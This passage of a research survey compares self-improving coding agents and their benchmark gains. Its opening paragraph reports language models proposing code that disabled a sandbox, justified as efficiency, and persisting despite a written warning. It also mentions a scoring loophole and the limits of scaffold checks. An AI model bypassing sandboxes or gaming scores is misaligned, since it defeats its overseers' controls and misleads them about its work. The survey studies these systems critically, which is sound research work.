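A loophole in the scoring code for an early version of the parity task gave some programs an accuracy of over 1000% when they returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape. Zelikman and colleagues also used a simple string search to check 10,000 proposed improvers from each OpenAI model for code that bypassed a sandbox. They found it in 0.42% of GPT-4's proposals and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. When the code included a comment on the change, the stated reason was something like efficiency. A written warning not to change the sandbox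 setting did not reduce the rate.

### SICA, where the best agent so far writes the next

STOP improves short programs that fit in a prompt, while SICA is a full coding agent that works on its own repository. The same program does the benchmark tasks and writes the next version of itself. Robeyns and colleagues started with a fairly elaborate version that could open and overwrite files, run shell commands, and pass parts of a job to sub-agents, which work in a separate conversation and return only their result. Most of the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini used for one sub-agent that handled hard reasoning.

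Each round begins with the newest version attempting all the benchmark tasks. The version with the highest utility so far, which may be an older one, then becomes the improver. It reads the archive of earlier results, picks an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the new version turns out worse, it stays in the archive as a record and the better version writes the next one too, a safeguard that STOP lacks.

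The utility of a version combines its score with what it costs and how long it takes:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

The score lies between 0 and 1. The system stops any task after 300 seconds and halves the utility for that task. An agent that solves a task in 150 seconds for $2 earns 0.5 for the solution, 0.2 for cost and 0.125 for time, or 0.825 in all. If it needs 290 seconds and $9 for the same solution, it earns about 0.53. An agent that fails after 30 seconds and $1 still earns 0.45. A quick, cheap failure can earn almost as much as a slow, expensive success, which may not match what a user wants.

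Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rounds for about $7,000. The benchmarks were 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and two sets of exercises in editing files and finding definitions in a codebase. On the SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 17%, and version 14 scored 53%. The last version scored 51%, and its average cost and time per problem were lower than the starting agent's.

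The score reached 38% in version 4, fell to 27% by version 8, and jumped to 47% in version 9, when the agent gained a tool for finding where code defines a name. Version 13 fell to 27% again and was slower and more expensive than version 12. An older version therefore became the improver and wrote version 14, which did best on SWE-bench of any version in the run.

A rise from 17% to 53% is too large to be luck, but luck could explain some of the smaller steps. With 50 tasks, chance often moves a score near 50% by about 7 points. Robeyns and colleagues also used the same tasks to pick improvers and to report results, so the best version's score is probably somewhat too high. They add that the 300-second limit held the early scores down, and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing. Part of the rise therefore came from the agent finishing in time rather than becoming able to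 solve harder problems.

SICA's score on LiveCodeBench rose only from 65% to 71%. In a separate experiment on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, SICA hardly improved. By itself, the o3-mini model scored 87% and 79% on those two benchmarks, while the starting agent averaged 76% across them. In many runs, the main agent handed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some later additions, meant to encourage careful reasoning, interrupted a model that had already learned to reason in training.

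### The Darwin Gödel Machine, where every working agent can become a parent

SICA always returns to its best version, so a version with a promising but unfinished idea rarely gets another chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses its parents at random, with odds that favour strong agents. Zhang and colleagues give each agent in the archive a weight:

wᵢ = sᵢ / (1 + nᵢ), where sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5)))

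αᵢ is the share of tasks the agent has solved, and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.05. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight has fallen to 0.05 too, and the search is about equally likely to pick either. No agent's chance falls to zero unless it has solved everything.

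The fixed instruction step then uses OpenAI's o1 model to diagnose the problem and decide what to change. The model receives the parent's code, the log of a failed task, the attempted fix and the benchmark's hidden tests. The handwritten prompt also includes advice on good agent design, such as making tools general and avoiding loops that may never end.

o1 writes a GitHub-style issue, and the parent handles it like any other coding task, except that the repository contains the parent's own code. The parent makes the change in a copy, and the copy becomes the child.

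Testing happens in stages to save money. A child first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive moves on to a 200-task stage. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. About half of the children in the SWE-bench run qualified.

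After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best SWE-bench agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced at the time. Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times. Scores on the smaller set of tasks that guided the search averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which cost about $22,000.

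Testing probably accounted for most of that bill. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing the 40 or so working children would have cost around $14,000. Running one on 60 Polyglot tasks with the cheaper o3-mini cost $5.

Because o1 sees the hidden tests, its advice could leak answers into the agents. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the starting agent's score, which is better evidence that it had learned something general. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

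The archive made a large difference in these runs. When the system kept only the latest working agent, it reached 23.0% on SWE-bench. When it kept the archive but always chose the top scorer as parent, much as SICA does, it reached 39.7%, close to the 39.0% of a control with a fixed improver. In the full system, the ancestors of the final winner included two agents that had scored below their own parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A rule that always picks the top scorer would not have chosen either one at that point. These comparisons are only suggestive because they were not each repeated several times, which would have cost tens of thousands of dollars on SWE-bench.

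The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the step that produces its instructions. The parent agent may become much better at programming over 80 rounds, but o1 still uses the same prompt to turn the logs into instructions for what the parent should build. Some of the gains are therefore due to o1 and the people who wrote the prompt. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available. They saw no fundamental obstacle to letting the agents diagnose themselves.

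In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues argue that this design suits coding better than other work. The original system can get better at improving itself because the benchmark rewards coding, and editing an agent is a coding task. They argue that this would fail for poetry, because an agent that learned to write better poems would not get better at changing its own code, and the fixed step could not adapt to compensate.

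### One edit in both systems

The agents in Meta Agent Search answer questions and don't open files, but suppose the same fixed designer built coding agents. In round 12, it writes an agent with a better file viewer, which shows a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file. Unlike earlier agents, this one doesn't fill its context window with irrelevant code, so it scores higher and the system stores it.

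In round 13, the agent's source code is part of the designer's prompt. The designer can copy the viewer into its next agent, combine it with a search tool from round 7, or overlook it among the other designs. But the designer itself never uses the viewer. It still gets all its information in one long prompt and writes its answer in one piece, as it did in round 1.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the edit begins with a failed task. The starting agent's editor could only show whole files. The shell tool's description included a command for printing a range of lines, but this helped only if the model used it. If an agent fails a task after reading several long files in full, o1 might identify the problem from the log and write an issue requesting a viewer that works by line range. The parent would then build the viewer with the old editor, so it would have to reproduce the whole file that contains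 the editor's code.

The child then uses the viewer on its benchmark tasks, just as the agent from round 12 did. If the system later selects that child as a parent, the child also uses the viewer on its own repository. If the next issue is, for example, to add a way to replace one piece of text without rewriting the file, the child can open only the lines it needs, make the change and pass both tools on to its own children. The actual SWE-bench run produced both tools.

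The viewer doesn't help with diagnosis, because that step still gives o1 the agent's code in a prompt. It also doesn't spread to other branches of the archive. Each parent works from its own code and an issue based on its own log, so an agent on another branch gets a line viewer only if o1 proposes one again and that agent builds it from scratch. Zhang and colleagues found that agents could implement the same idea in very different ways, with very different scores. A fixed designer that reads the whole archive could have copied the version that worked.

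## Changes made while the agent is working

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an improvement such as a better file viewer helps only later agents, not the agent that needed it. An agent that edits its own code while running can build a tool and use it in the same run. But because the program it is changing has to keep running, a bad edit can stop the agent's work.

### Gödel Agent, which replaces its own functions

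Gödel Agent's monkey patching works because a running Python program looks up a function by name every time it calls one. If the agent assigns a new function to an old name, the next call will use the new function. A call already in progress continues with the old code. Most agents' main loop is a single call that lasts for the whole job, so a replacement for that loop would never start. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem with a main function that calls itself for each new round.

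The agent has four basic actions:

- Inspect: read its current code and variables from memory.
- Interact: run its current task-solving function on validation questions and get a score.
- Update: replace some of its code with a new version that the model has written.
- Continue: call the main function again, which starts the next round.

Suppose the agent is working on the school mathematics problems in MGSM. It starts with a function called `solver`, which prompts a model to reason step by step. The agent reads its own code and gives it to the model with the goal and the latest score. The model might replace `solver` with a version that collects five answers and picks the most common, as the agent's final version for MGSM does. The agent then tests the new version. In the next round, the model receives the new code and score, and can keep the change, revise it or restore the old function.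 It can also update the main function this way, which is how the improver evolves.

If the new `solver` crashes, an error handler skips the remaining actions and passes the error message to the next round, where the model can try to fix the problem. But an update to the main function can break the code that calls the model or starts the next round, and then the agent can no longer repair itself. SICA is less exposed to this failure because its outer loop, which the agent cannot edit, chooses which version writes the next one.

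Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials on MGSM. Four ended unexpectedly, which they say typically happens when the agent has modified its own improvement code. Bad edits temporarily lowered the score in 92 trials. Most runs recovered, but 14 finished with a worse policy than they had started with.

They also compared the finished agents with Meta Agent Search. GPT-4o made the edits, and in the restricted version GPT-3.5 answered the test questions.

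| Benchmark | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent, restricted to GPT-3.5 | Gödel Agent, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM | 53.4 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| MMLU | 69.6 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

The unrestricted agent scored so high mainly because it called stronger models. The restricted agent's lead is clearly larger than the margins of error only on MGSM.

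Even that lead is uncertain, because Yin and colleagues took the Meta Agent Search scores from Hu and colleagues' paper and did not rerun the search. Meta Agent Search's scores on MGSM have ranged from 41.2% to 67.5% across experiments, so the comparison is weak evidence that live editing produces better agents than an outside designer. Live editing may be cheaper. Yin and colleagues estimate that one process of 30 rounds costs about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search, although they ran six processes for each benchmark.

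Some edits were drastic. One agent was working on the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its prompts, it wrote an ordinary search program and solved every puzzle. Other edits were careless. The best agent for MMLU shows the model some worked examples before each question, and one of them is the placeholder "Lorem Ipsum?" with the answer A.

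### Live-SWE-agent, which writes tools as it goes

Live-SWE-agent, from November 2025, changes much less of itself. Xia and colleagues started with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is the shell, and changed two pieces of text. The opening prompt now explains how to write a tool as a Python script and tells the agent to make at least a simple one for editing files. After each command, the scaffold also adds a reminder to the output to reflect on the work so far and decide whether a new tool would help with the current task. If the output is very long, the scaffold instead suggests a narrower command or a tool that shows fewer lines.

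This can help the agent catch failed edits. The standard shell command for replacing text, `sed`, reports success even when the old text does not appear in the file, so the agent may proceed as if it had fixed a bug when it has changed nothing. The editing tool that the agent wrote prints a warning in this case. For another task, the agent wrote a small analyser that finds definitions and references in Go code, and the agent fixed a bug that the previous best agent could not.

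The table shows results on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

Each gain is small enough that chance could explain it, but the improvement across all four models is more convincing. On SWE-Bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while SWE-agent, which has handmade tools, solved 43.6% with the same model. Both scores are now far below the 80.3% that the updated version of *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) reports for systems built on Claude Fable 5.

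Xia and colleagues tested the two changes separately on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain scaffold solved 62%. With the new opening prompt alone, the agent wrote an average of 2.92 tools per task but solved only 64%. Adding the reminder raised the number of tools to 3.28 and the score to 76%. They think the reminder leads the agent to write tools that suit the particular issue. However, the reminder also makes the model review its work after almost every command, which might help even if the model wrote no tools. They did not test a reminder without tool-writing. The 14-point gain on these tasks is much larger than the 4.8 points the same model gained on the full benchmark.

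Weaker models can do worse when they write their own tools. GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% on the 50 tasks, because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

Xia and colleagues also compared their agent with ones from offline searches, using a set of 60 tasks and scores from earlier work. Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0%, seven tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent, which solved 53.3% after a search that took 1,231 hours. Live-SWE-agent needs no search beforehand, but it discards its tools after each task and has to build them again for the next, so it may write the same tool many times.

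### Whether writing a script is self-modification

Saving scripts can reasonably be called ordinary tool use, since agents write them all the time. In an experiment in *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol worked through OSWorld 2, a benchmark of computer tasks, and saved at least one script or similar file in 84.8% of the tasks. It created 776 executable files and used 192 of them more than once. If saving a script counts as self-modification, most capable agents already modify themselves, and the term becomes much less useful.

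A script also differs from a built-in tool in how the model keeps track of it. Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exo* that a scaffold often includes its own tools directly in what the model reads, but the model has to remember and manage any scripts it leaves in its working environment.

One argument for calling Live-SWE-agent's search tool a self-modification is that the tool is not part of the bug fix, and the agent keeps using it in later steps. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to the software that an agent is fixing from changes to the agent's own reusable parts, and counts this tool as a change to the agent even if it lasts for only one task. If an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine added the same tool to its repository, people would readily call it a self-edit, though the tool would do the same job and differ mainly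 in how long it lasted.

The second view makes sense for measuring performance, because the agent works differently once it has the tool. What the edit can affect matters more for controlling the agent. A script makes some actions easier, but the agent could already have done them through the shell. If the script cannot modify the scaffold's own files, it cannot change what the scaffold puts in the next prompt, when the main loop stops, or which checks it runs.

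### Edits that carry over to later tasks

The simplest thing an agent can keep is a written lesson. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that can search a store of past experience before it handles a request and save new lessons for later requests. It can also correct a lesson that was nearly right but incomplete, and report which lessons were relevant.

More memory does not always help. Zhou and colleagues cite CTIM-Rover, which added lessons from earlier tasks to an existing coding agent and did no better than the original. Its developers suspect that irrelevant memories distracted the model.

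Other systems also keep procedures that the agent can run. In *Prime Agent* (2026), an agent can save facts, notes on how to behave, executable skills and descriptions of helper agents. The runtime applies these edits between turns, so they can affect the rest of the current session. An entry normally lasts only for that session, but the agent can ask to make it global so that later sessions load it too. The agent can add to its base prompt in this way but cannot rewrite it.

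A tool that an agent keeps can eventually save more work than it took to make. Wei and colleagues describe a demonstration in which OpenAI's Codex agent processed spreadsheets from a company's regional offices. It wrote tools for looking up and summarising data, which cut the number of tool calls on the first task from 13 to 3 but increased the time by 55% and the tokens by 16%. By the fifth task, it had used about 110,000 fewer tokens overall than an agent that did not keep tools. The exact savings are uncertain because this was a single demonstration and its two sets of figures for the first task do not match.

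Exo goes further by letting an agent rewrite most of its scaffold during a task and keep the result. The agent can edit its tools, prompts, memory, the code that selects the model's input, and its strategy for making improvements. This part starts at about 1,000 lines. The agent is not supposed to change the runtime, which is about 20,000 lines, stores the full history, and controls when new code takes effect.

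In Exo, the agent edits its code as ordinary files and then asks to switch to the new version. A separate program, the guardian, builds that version and activates it if the build succeeds. The new version continues the same task with the full history and working files intact, and later tasks also start with it. Unlike the eight systems compared earlier, Exo is already in use and has an improver that can itself evolve and makes lasting edits while the agent is running. Krentsel and colleagues say Exo has handled on the order of 10,000 tasks in production, though their measurements come from a game and three benchmarks.

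The game was based on RuneScape, an online role-playing game. In one run, the agent had to train a character's combat skills to the maximum. It wrote a tool that carried out a series of attacks without calling the model for each one. When the character repeatedly failed to hit some targets, the agent changed the tool to skip them and retreat sooner. It also cut the number of earlier turns described in the model's input.

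These edits raised costs at first. After ten minutes, Exo had spent $0.31 on model calls, while two agents with fixed scaffolds, Codex and Pi, had spent $0.12 and $0.16. By the end, Exo had spent $3.71, compared with $7.26 for Codex and $7.95 for Pi. Exo then repeated the task on a new account for $1.92, using the scaffold from the first run without further edits. Codex and Pi, which also kept their history and files, spent $6.87 and $10.89 on the repeat. Each figure comes from a single run.

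AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps, provides a better-controlled test. Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo with the same starting agent without the ability to edit its scaffold. Both agents worked through 50 tasks, with feedback after each one on whether they had succeeded, and then attempted 100 new tasks without feedback. Over three runs, both solved 96.9% of the new tasks, but Exo cost an average of $0.141 per task, compared with $0.359 for the fixed agent. Exo was still cheaper with the cost of learning included.

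The edits made the agent cheaper to run but did not measurably change how often it succeeded. The new tasks were variants of the ones it had practised on. A deployed agent often has no grader to check whether it has succeeded.

The savings depend on how repetitive the task is and on the model. When the goal in the game was to finish as many different quests as possible, Exo spent $0.28 per quest point, while Codex spent $0.24 and Pi $0.21. Each quest needed different steps, so the tools Exo built had little further use. With the weaker GPT-5 mini on AppWorld, Exo made few edits, did not reuse the tools it created, and performed about as well as the fixed agent.

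*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) found a similar dependence on the model when agents edited their scaffolds between batches of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 5 points on held-out tasks, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna fell below its starting score.

When live edits last, one faulty edit can also disable both the agent and the code that would repair it, because they are the same program. Krentsel and colleagues call this problem "fate-sharing", and it ended some of Gödel Agent's runs. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (2026) notes that fully restarting the program after an edit interrupts current tasks and loses whatever the program held only in memory. Replacing one component without a restart can silently break others that depend on it. Exo stores the history outside the part that the agent edits, so a bad edit cannot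 erase it. But Exo's default guardian checks only that the new code builds, so it will also activate code that builds but works badly.

### Responding to what nobody foresaw

An offline search can prepare an agent only for the kinds of problem in the search's tasks, or for others that need the same tools. Live-SWE-agent wrote its tool for reading library catalogue records because it encountered a bug involving those files. Xia and colleagues say the need for such a tool was not obvious at the start, and that giving the model every tool that might be useful could confuse it. Exo's agent likewise learned from its failures in the game that it should skip some targets.

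Some developers have no suitable tasks on which to search for a design. Krentsel and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of the teams interviewed evaluated their agents without a benchmark. Even with a benchmark, testing many versions is slow when each task takes days.

An agent with a fixed scaffold can adapt to some extent by reasoning about the problem or writing a script, but it cannot correct a fault in the scaffold itself. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that notices that most of its diagnostic output is irrelevant, while its scaffold keeps including that output in every prompt. An agent that can edit its scaffold can fix this during the task.

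The disadvantage is that the agent has little evidence when it makes the edit. A search can compare dozens of versions on the same tasks, whereas an agent in the middle of a job may have seen a problem only once. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between using feedback while it is fresh and waiting until there is enough of it to test a change properly.

Developers could use both methods. The reminder that leads Live-SWE-agent to write tools is part of a fixed scaffold, and an offline search might find a better version of it. The agent could still write new tools during a task, such as a reader for an unfamiliar file format.

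## Whether improving the improver speeds up later improvement

When an agent can edit its own improver, a good edit may improve both the agent's work and every edit that follows, so improvement could speed up over time. This hope is the main reason for building an evolving improver, since a fixed one is simpler and can also make agents much better.

### The compounding argument

For improvement to compound in this way, four things have to be true:

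- Some edits make the improver better at improving agents.
- A better improver then writes better edits.
- The system keeps those edits, even if they do not raise the agent's score straight away.
- New improvements do not become harder to find faster than the improver becomes better at finding them.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the last condition. Suppose an improver removes 10% of an agent's errors in its first step. With each later step, the share of the remaining errors that it removes can stay the same, grow by a tenth, or shrink by a tenth.

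| Share of remaining errors removed | Errors left after 3 steps | Errors left after 10 steps | Removed in the tenth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 73% | 35% | 3.9 points |
| Grows by a tenth each step | 70% | 17% | 5.4 points |
| Shrinks by a tenth each step | 75% | 51% | 2.1 points |

The three cases end far apart, but after three steps they differ by only one or two tasks on a benchmark of 50. The gains in points also get smaller in every row. Even the improver that keeps getting better removes 10 points of errors in its first step but only 5.4 in its tenth, because fewer errors are left. A score curve can therefore flatten even while the improver is getting better.

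The reverse can happen too. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, use a simple model in which an agent has L features, d of them wrong, and each task needs k features to be right at once. The agent then solves a task with this probability:

((L − d) / L)ᵏ

Suppose there are 20 features and each task needs four. Repairing one feature raises the score from 6% to 9% when ten are wrong, but from 66% to 81% when two are wrong. An improver that repaired exactly one feature per step would therefore raise the score by more each time without getting any better itself.

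So the shape of a score curve is weak evidence of compounding. A better test is to run the same search twice, once with an evolving improver and once with the improver frozen in its original form. Even this test cannot establish that improvement keeps accelerating. Suppose the improver removes 10% of the remaining errors in the first step, and the first edit then raises that rate to 15%, where it stays. After ten steps, 21% of the errors remain, compared with 35% for the frozen improver, even though the evolving improver got better only once.

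### Hyperagents with and without a fixed improver

*Hyperagents* reports the largest difference between the two kinds of improver. Zhang and colleagues tested their system, DGM-Hyperagents, mostly on tasks other than coding. Getting better at those tasks does not make an agent better at editing code, so the improver has to get better separately.

They ran the search for 100 rounds on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In reward design, it writes the reward function for the simulated four-legged robot. They deliberately kept the starting program simple. Its task agent called a model once and returned the reply, and its improver had a shell, a file tool and a short instruction to modify the code. The table gives the median score on held-out tasks over five runs of each method.

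| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed improver, with archive | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Evolving improver, without archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

DGM-Hyperagents did significantly better than the fixed improver on both kinds of task. It also did significantly better than the version without an archive, so an evolving improver alone was not enough.

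The zeros for paper review exaggerate the difference, though. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its replies were in the wrong format, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an interface failure rather than a lack of reviewing ability. Accuracy figures stored in one run's memory imply that conferences had accepted about half of the papers in its practice set, so random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. Most of the gain from 0.0 to 0.710 probably came from learning to format answers correctly rather than from learning to judge papers.

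The format problem may have held back reward design as well. Each new agent first took a small test in each area. If it failed either one, it skipped the remaining training tasks in both areas and scored zero on them. Until an improver fixed the format of the reviews, the search had little information about which agents wrote better rewards.

The fixed improver usually failed to solve a formatting problem in 100 rounds, but it was very weak, and almost any change might have helped it. The hand-customised baseline supports this reading. After people rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instruction step for the two new areas, the system scored 0.590 and 0.348. DGM-Hyperagents had higher medians, but the differences were not statistically significant. Five runs are too few to show that the two methods are equally good, but the results suggest that a person could have achieved much of what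 the evolving improver did by writing a better prompt.

On the held-out task of raising the robot's torso, agents from DGM-Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while those from the hand-customised system often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. This difference favours DGM-Hyperagents, but it scored only slightly higher than simple human solutions, such as a default reward that just measured the target and scored 0.348.

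Making the whole improver editable brought no visible advantage on coding tasks. DGM-Hyperagents raised its score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine went from 14.2% to 30.7% in the same number of rounds. The original's handwritten instruction step already suited coding, so there was less for an evolving improver to fix.

### Taking an improver to a new kind of task

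The score at the end of a search mixes the quality of the improver with the quality of the task agent that it has been working on. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze an improver, give it a task agent, and let it produce k new agents from that one and its descendants. They choose the best new agent by its validation score and then calculate:

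imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the agent it started from

They applied this to grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a kind of task that the earlier runs had not included. The improvers and task agents came either from the bare starting program or from the earlier runs on reviews and robots. Each combination ran for 50 rounds.

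| Improver | Task agent | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
| Original | Transferred | 0.100 |
| Transferred | Original | 0.620 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 |

This transfer result is the best evidence that edits can make an improver better in a general way. The transferred improver had no prior exposure to the grading task, and it did almost as well with the original task agent as with the transferred one. When Zhang and colleagues transferred agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine, imp@50 was 0.0, so those runs had not produced an improver that worked in a new area.

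The caveats from the earlier experiment apply here too. The original task agent scored zero because of its output format, so part of the 0.620 comes from fixing the format. The result for the transferred task agent is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.560, so the original improver must have done fairly well in some of those runs.

The evolved improvers had added some general tools to their own code. One was a performance tracker that recorded each generation's score and calculated whether recent scores were better than older ones. Another was a memory for conclusions and plans. An entry from one run recorded that generation 55 predicted 63% of paper acceptance decisions correctly but was too harsh, while generation 64 was right 61% of the time and better balanced. A later change had overcorrected, so the agent accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The improver used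 these notes to write new criteria for rejection.

An improver with such notes can avoid repeating a mistake without working through old results again, as the original had to. But notes can also preserve noise. The memory recorded the difference between 63% and 61% as a finding about which version was best, although on about 100 papers that difference could easily be chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a transferred improver continues to evolve, by running DGM-Hyperagents on the grading task for 200 rounds from either the transferred agents or the original one. The transferred agents improved faster at first, but the final scores were 0.640 from the transferred agents and 0.610 from the original, a difference that was not statistically significant. If improvement compounded strongly, the early lead should have widened.

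Those 200 rounds also added very little to what the transferred improver had achieved without changing itself further, when it produced agents that scored 0.630 in a quarter of the rounds. Zhang and colleagues correctly point out that gains become harder to make as scores rise, but this is also the reason to doubt that returns keep up with the improver's skill. There was still some room for improvement, since a grader designed by people scored 0.670 on the same test. A search that started from that grader and a transferred improver reached 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

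Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They present this as a long-term aim.

### Fixed improvers in coding and in a game

Three other systems provide the same comparison, including the original Darwin Gödel Machine and SelfSearch. SelfSearch is unusual because it uses no task scores during the search. Yang and colleagues had the agent learn from editing itself. In each generation, the agent searches the records of the previous generation's editing sessions for a weakness, such as a command whose output was too long to read, and fixes it in its successor.

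Two lines of agents do this in parallel for ten generations, and each line reads the records of both. One has instructions to add missing capabilities, and the other to get better at changing its approach when something goes wrong. Yang and colleagues expected that editing an agent would help with ordinary coding because both involve reading unfamiliar code, finding faults and checking repairs.

The method worked, but its gains were uneven. With the GPT-5.6 models, one line's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 43.8% to 55.1%, while the other's rose only to 44.9%. The search with DeepSeek models cost $4.03, about half as much as two searches that used task scores, and its agents did about as well as theirs. On Terminal-Bench, one of these agents tied with Codex, the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison that used the same model.

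The third comparison uses Combat, one of a set of text-based and other games. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the Hyperagents method to an existing scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, which played the game. They ran the method once with an improver that could change and once with a fixed one.

The last column of the table below shows how much of the gain was possible without changing the improver. The SelfSearch rows give averages over the two lines of agents on SWE-bench Verified.

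| Experiment | Start | Fixed improver | Evolving improver | Share of the gain with a fixed improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 63% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 58% |
| SelfSearch, GPT-5.6 | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% | None |
| SelfSearch, DeepSeek V4 | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Combat | 0.751 | 1.207 | 1.326 | 79% |

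The evolving improver finished ahead in every row. That consistency counts for something, but several of the differences are small.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has the most convincing lead over a version with a fixed improver. It solved 19 of 50 Polyglot tasks, against 14 for the fixed version, a gap much larger than the usual variation between runs of the full system. The fixed version's score rose in the early rounds and then levelled off.

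Part of the evolving improver's advantage in the SWE-bench runs was that it wasted fewer attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.3% of the new agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% for the fixed improver. Over 80 rounds, that is about 41 working agents versus 26. The fixed improver was still using the original whole-file editor, which may be why it broke so many agents.

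Greater reliability helps, but only up to a limit. An improver that already produces a working agent half the time can at most double its output of working agents by making fewer mistakes. Further speedup would require better ideas about what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, those ideas came from the fixed instruction step.

SelfSearch provides much weaker evidence. Each average covers 240 task outcomes, 120 for each line of agents. The evolving improver led by 1.7 points with GPT-5.6 and 2.9 points with DeepSeek, or about 4 and 7 outcomes. With GPT-5.6, the fixed improver did slightly better in one of the two lines. Yang and colleagues ran only one search for each setting, and differences this small could come from chance in either the search or the tests.

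They also removed the records of earlier sessions while letting the improver evolve. This lowered the averages by 2.1 and 2.9 points, about as much as freezing the improver did, so the information available to an improver may matter as much as its code.

The Combat result comes from a single game, and the fixed improver achieved about four fifths of the gain there. Xu and colleagues' main experiment raises a different doubt, because the agent could edit its improver but seems not to have done so.

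### Whether the search keeps better improvers

In that experiment, Xu and colleagues ran three self-improvement methods on six games, partly to test whether gains carried over to harder or different games. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the 915 changes that remained in the final agents by the part of the system each one altered. About 88% altered prompts or memory, the rest altered tools and other code, and none altered the improver.

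Of those changes, 345 came from Hyperagents, the only one of the three methods designed to allow edits to the improver. It could change its entire repository. It kept no edits to the improver, but its score on new Combat games still rose from 0.597 to 1.433. The separate experiment with an evolving improver reached 1.326, although the two started from different scaffolds.

In Zhang and colleagues' own runs, by contrast, improvers added memory and performance tracking to themselves. The way the benchmark compares candidates may explain the difference. After each game, the benchmark runs a proposed agent on the same game, and the method uses that score to decide what to keep. A better improver would not change that score. The assignment also matters. When Xu and colleagues adapted the method to DeepSeek Harness and explicitly allowed the improver to evolve, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the retained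 changes altered the improver, depending on the model.

SelfSearch produced an edit that a score-based search could miss. In the sixth generation, one GPT-5.6 agent built a tool for reading the long records of earlier editing sessions. In the next generation, the agent used this reader to study the other line's work and copy a text-search tool, which later proved useful on benchmark tasks. Agents never used the reader on any of the 269 benchmark tasks, so it could not have raised the score of the agent that built it. It survived because SelfSearch passes every revision on to the next generation.

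Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found this problem more widely in self-improving coding agents. An agent's benchmark score does not reliably predict its capacity for further improvement, so a search that favors high scorers may select agents whose descendants perform poorly.

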